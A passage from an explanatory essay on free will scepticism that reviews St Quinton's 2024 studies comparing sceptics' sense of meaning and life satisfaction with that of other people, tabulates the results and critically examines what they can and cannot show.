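Sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso can also ask which part of the belief has the useful effect. If Maya tries harder because she thinks "I can do better next time", she can keep that thought without believing in ultimate free will. Remorse is a harder case. She can regret hurting her friend and want to make it up to him, but if remorse also involves feeling that she deserves to suffer, the sceptic has to give that part up. Anyone who defends the illusion also has to weigh its harms, which may include needless shame and harsher punishment.

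### How convinced sceptics are doing

People who have already given up the belief in free will can report what life is like without it. *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory* (St Quinton, 2024) took this approach in three studies with 620 people in total. Participants read a definition of an incompatibilist free will sceptic and said whether they agreed with the position. They also used seven-point scales to rate their belief in free will, how meaningful their lives were and how satisfied they were with them.

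The first study recruited people through social media and free will forums, and the second through Mechanical Turk. The third compared sceptics with two groups of people who had read either the Crick text against free will or a neutral passage.

| Study | Group | People | Belief in free will | Meaning | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptics | 105 | 1.17 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| 1 | Others | 115 | 4.74 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
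| 2 | Sceptics | 87 | 1.42 | 3.80 | 3.68 |
| 2 | Others | 99 | 4.65 | 4.06 | 3.93 |
| 3 | Sceptics | 78 | 1.09 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| 3 | Neutral passage | 67 | 5.11 | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| 3 | Text against free will | 69 | 4.39 | 3.33 | 3.24 |

The sceptics scored slightly lower than the ordinary comparison group on both meaning and satisfaction in every study. None of these differences was significant, and St Quinton concludes that the sceptics' disbelief is not associated with less meaning or satisfaction. But if we pool the three comparisons, the sceptics were less satisfied by about 0.22 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.39. For meaning, the difference was about 0.17 and only just significant. So the results fit a small disadvantage better than none.

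Even this small difference may not be caused by scepticism. Dissatisfied people may find the arguments against free will more convincing, and people who find scepticism unbearable may abandon it and so not be counted among the sceptics. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk sample agreed with the sceptical position, which is surprising if most people believe in free will, so the sample may have been unusual in other ways.

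The third study suggests that satisfaction does not fall in simple proportion to belief in free will. People who read the text against free will believed in it 0.72 points less than those who read the neutral passage, and were 1.28 points less satisfied. At that rate, the sceptics, whose belief was about 4 points lower, would have been about 7 points less satisfied, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, but the difference was only half a point. The text may have lowered people's mood directly, or readers may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. St Quinton suggests that convinced sceptics, unlike people who have just read that free will is an illusion, have had time to think through what their view implies.

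The sceptics had not read the text and were not a randomly chosen group, so we can't tell whether its readers would have come to feel the same way. St Quinton also did not measure effort, honesty or learning. The studies are good evidence that people can reject free will and still find their lives about as meaningful and satisfying as other people do. They don't show whether a sceptic in Maya's place would have kept her temper on Friday.
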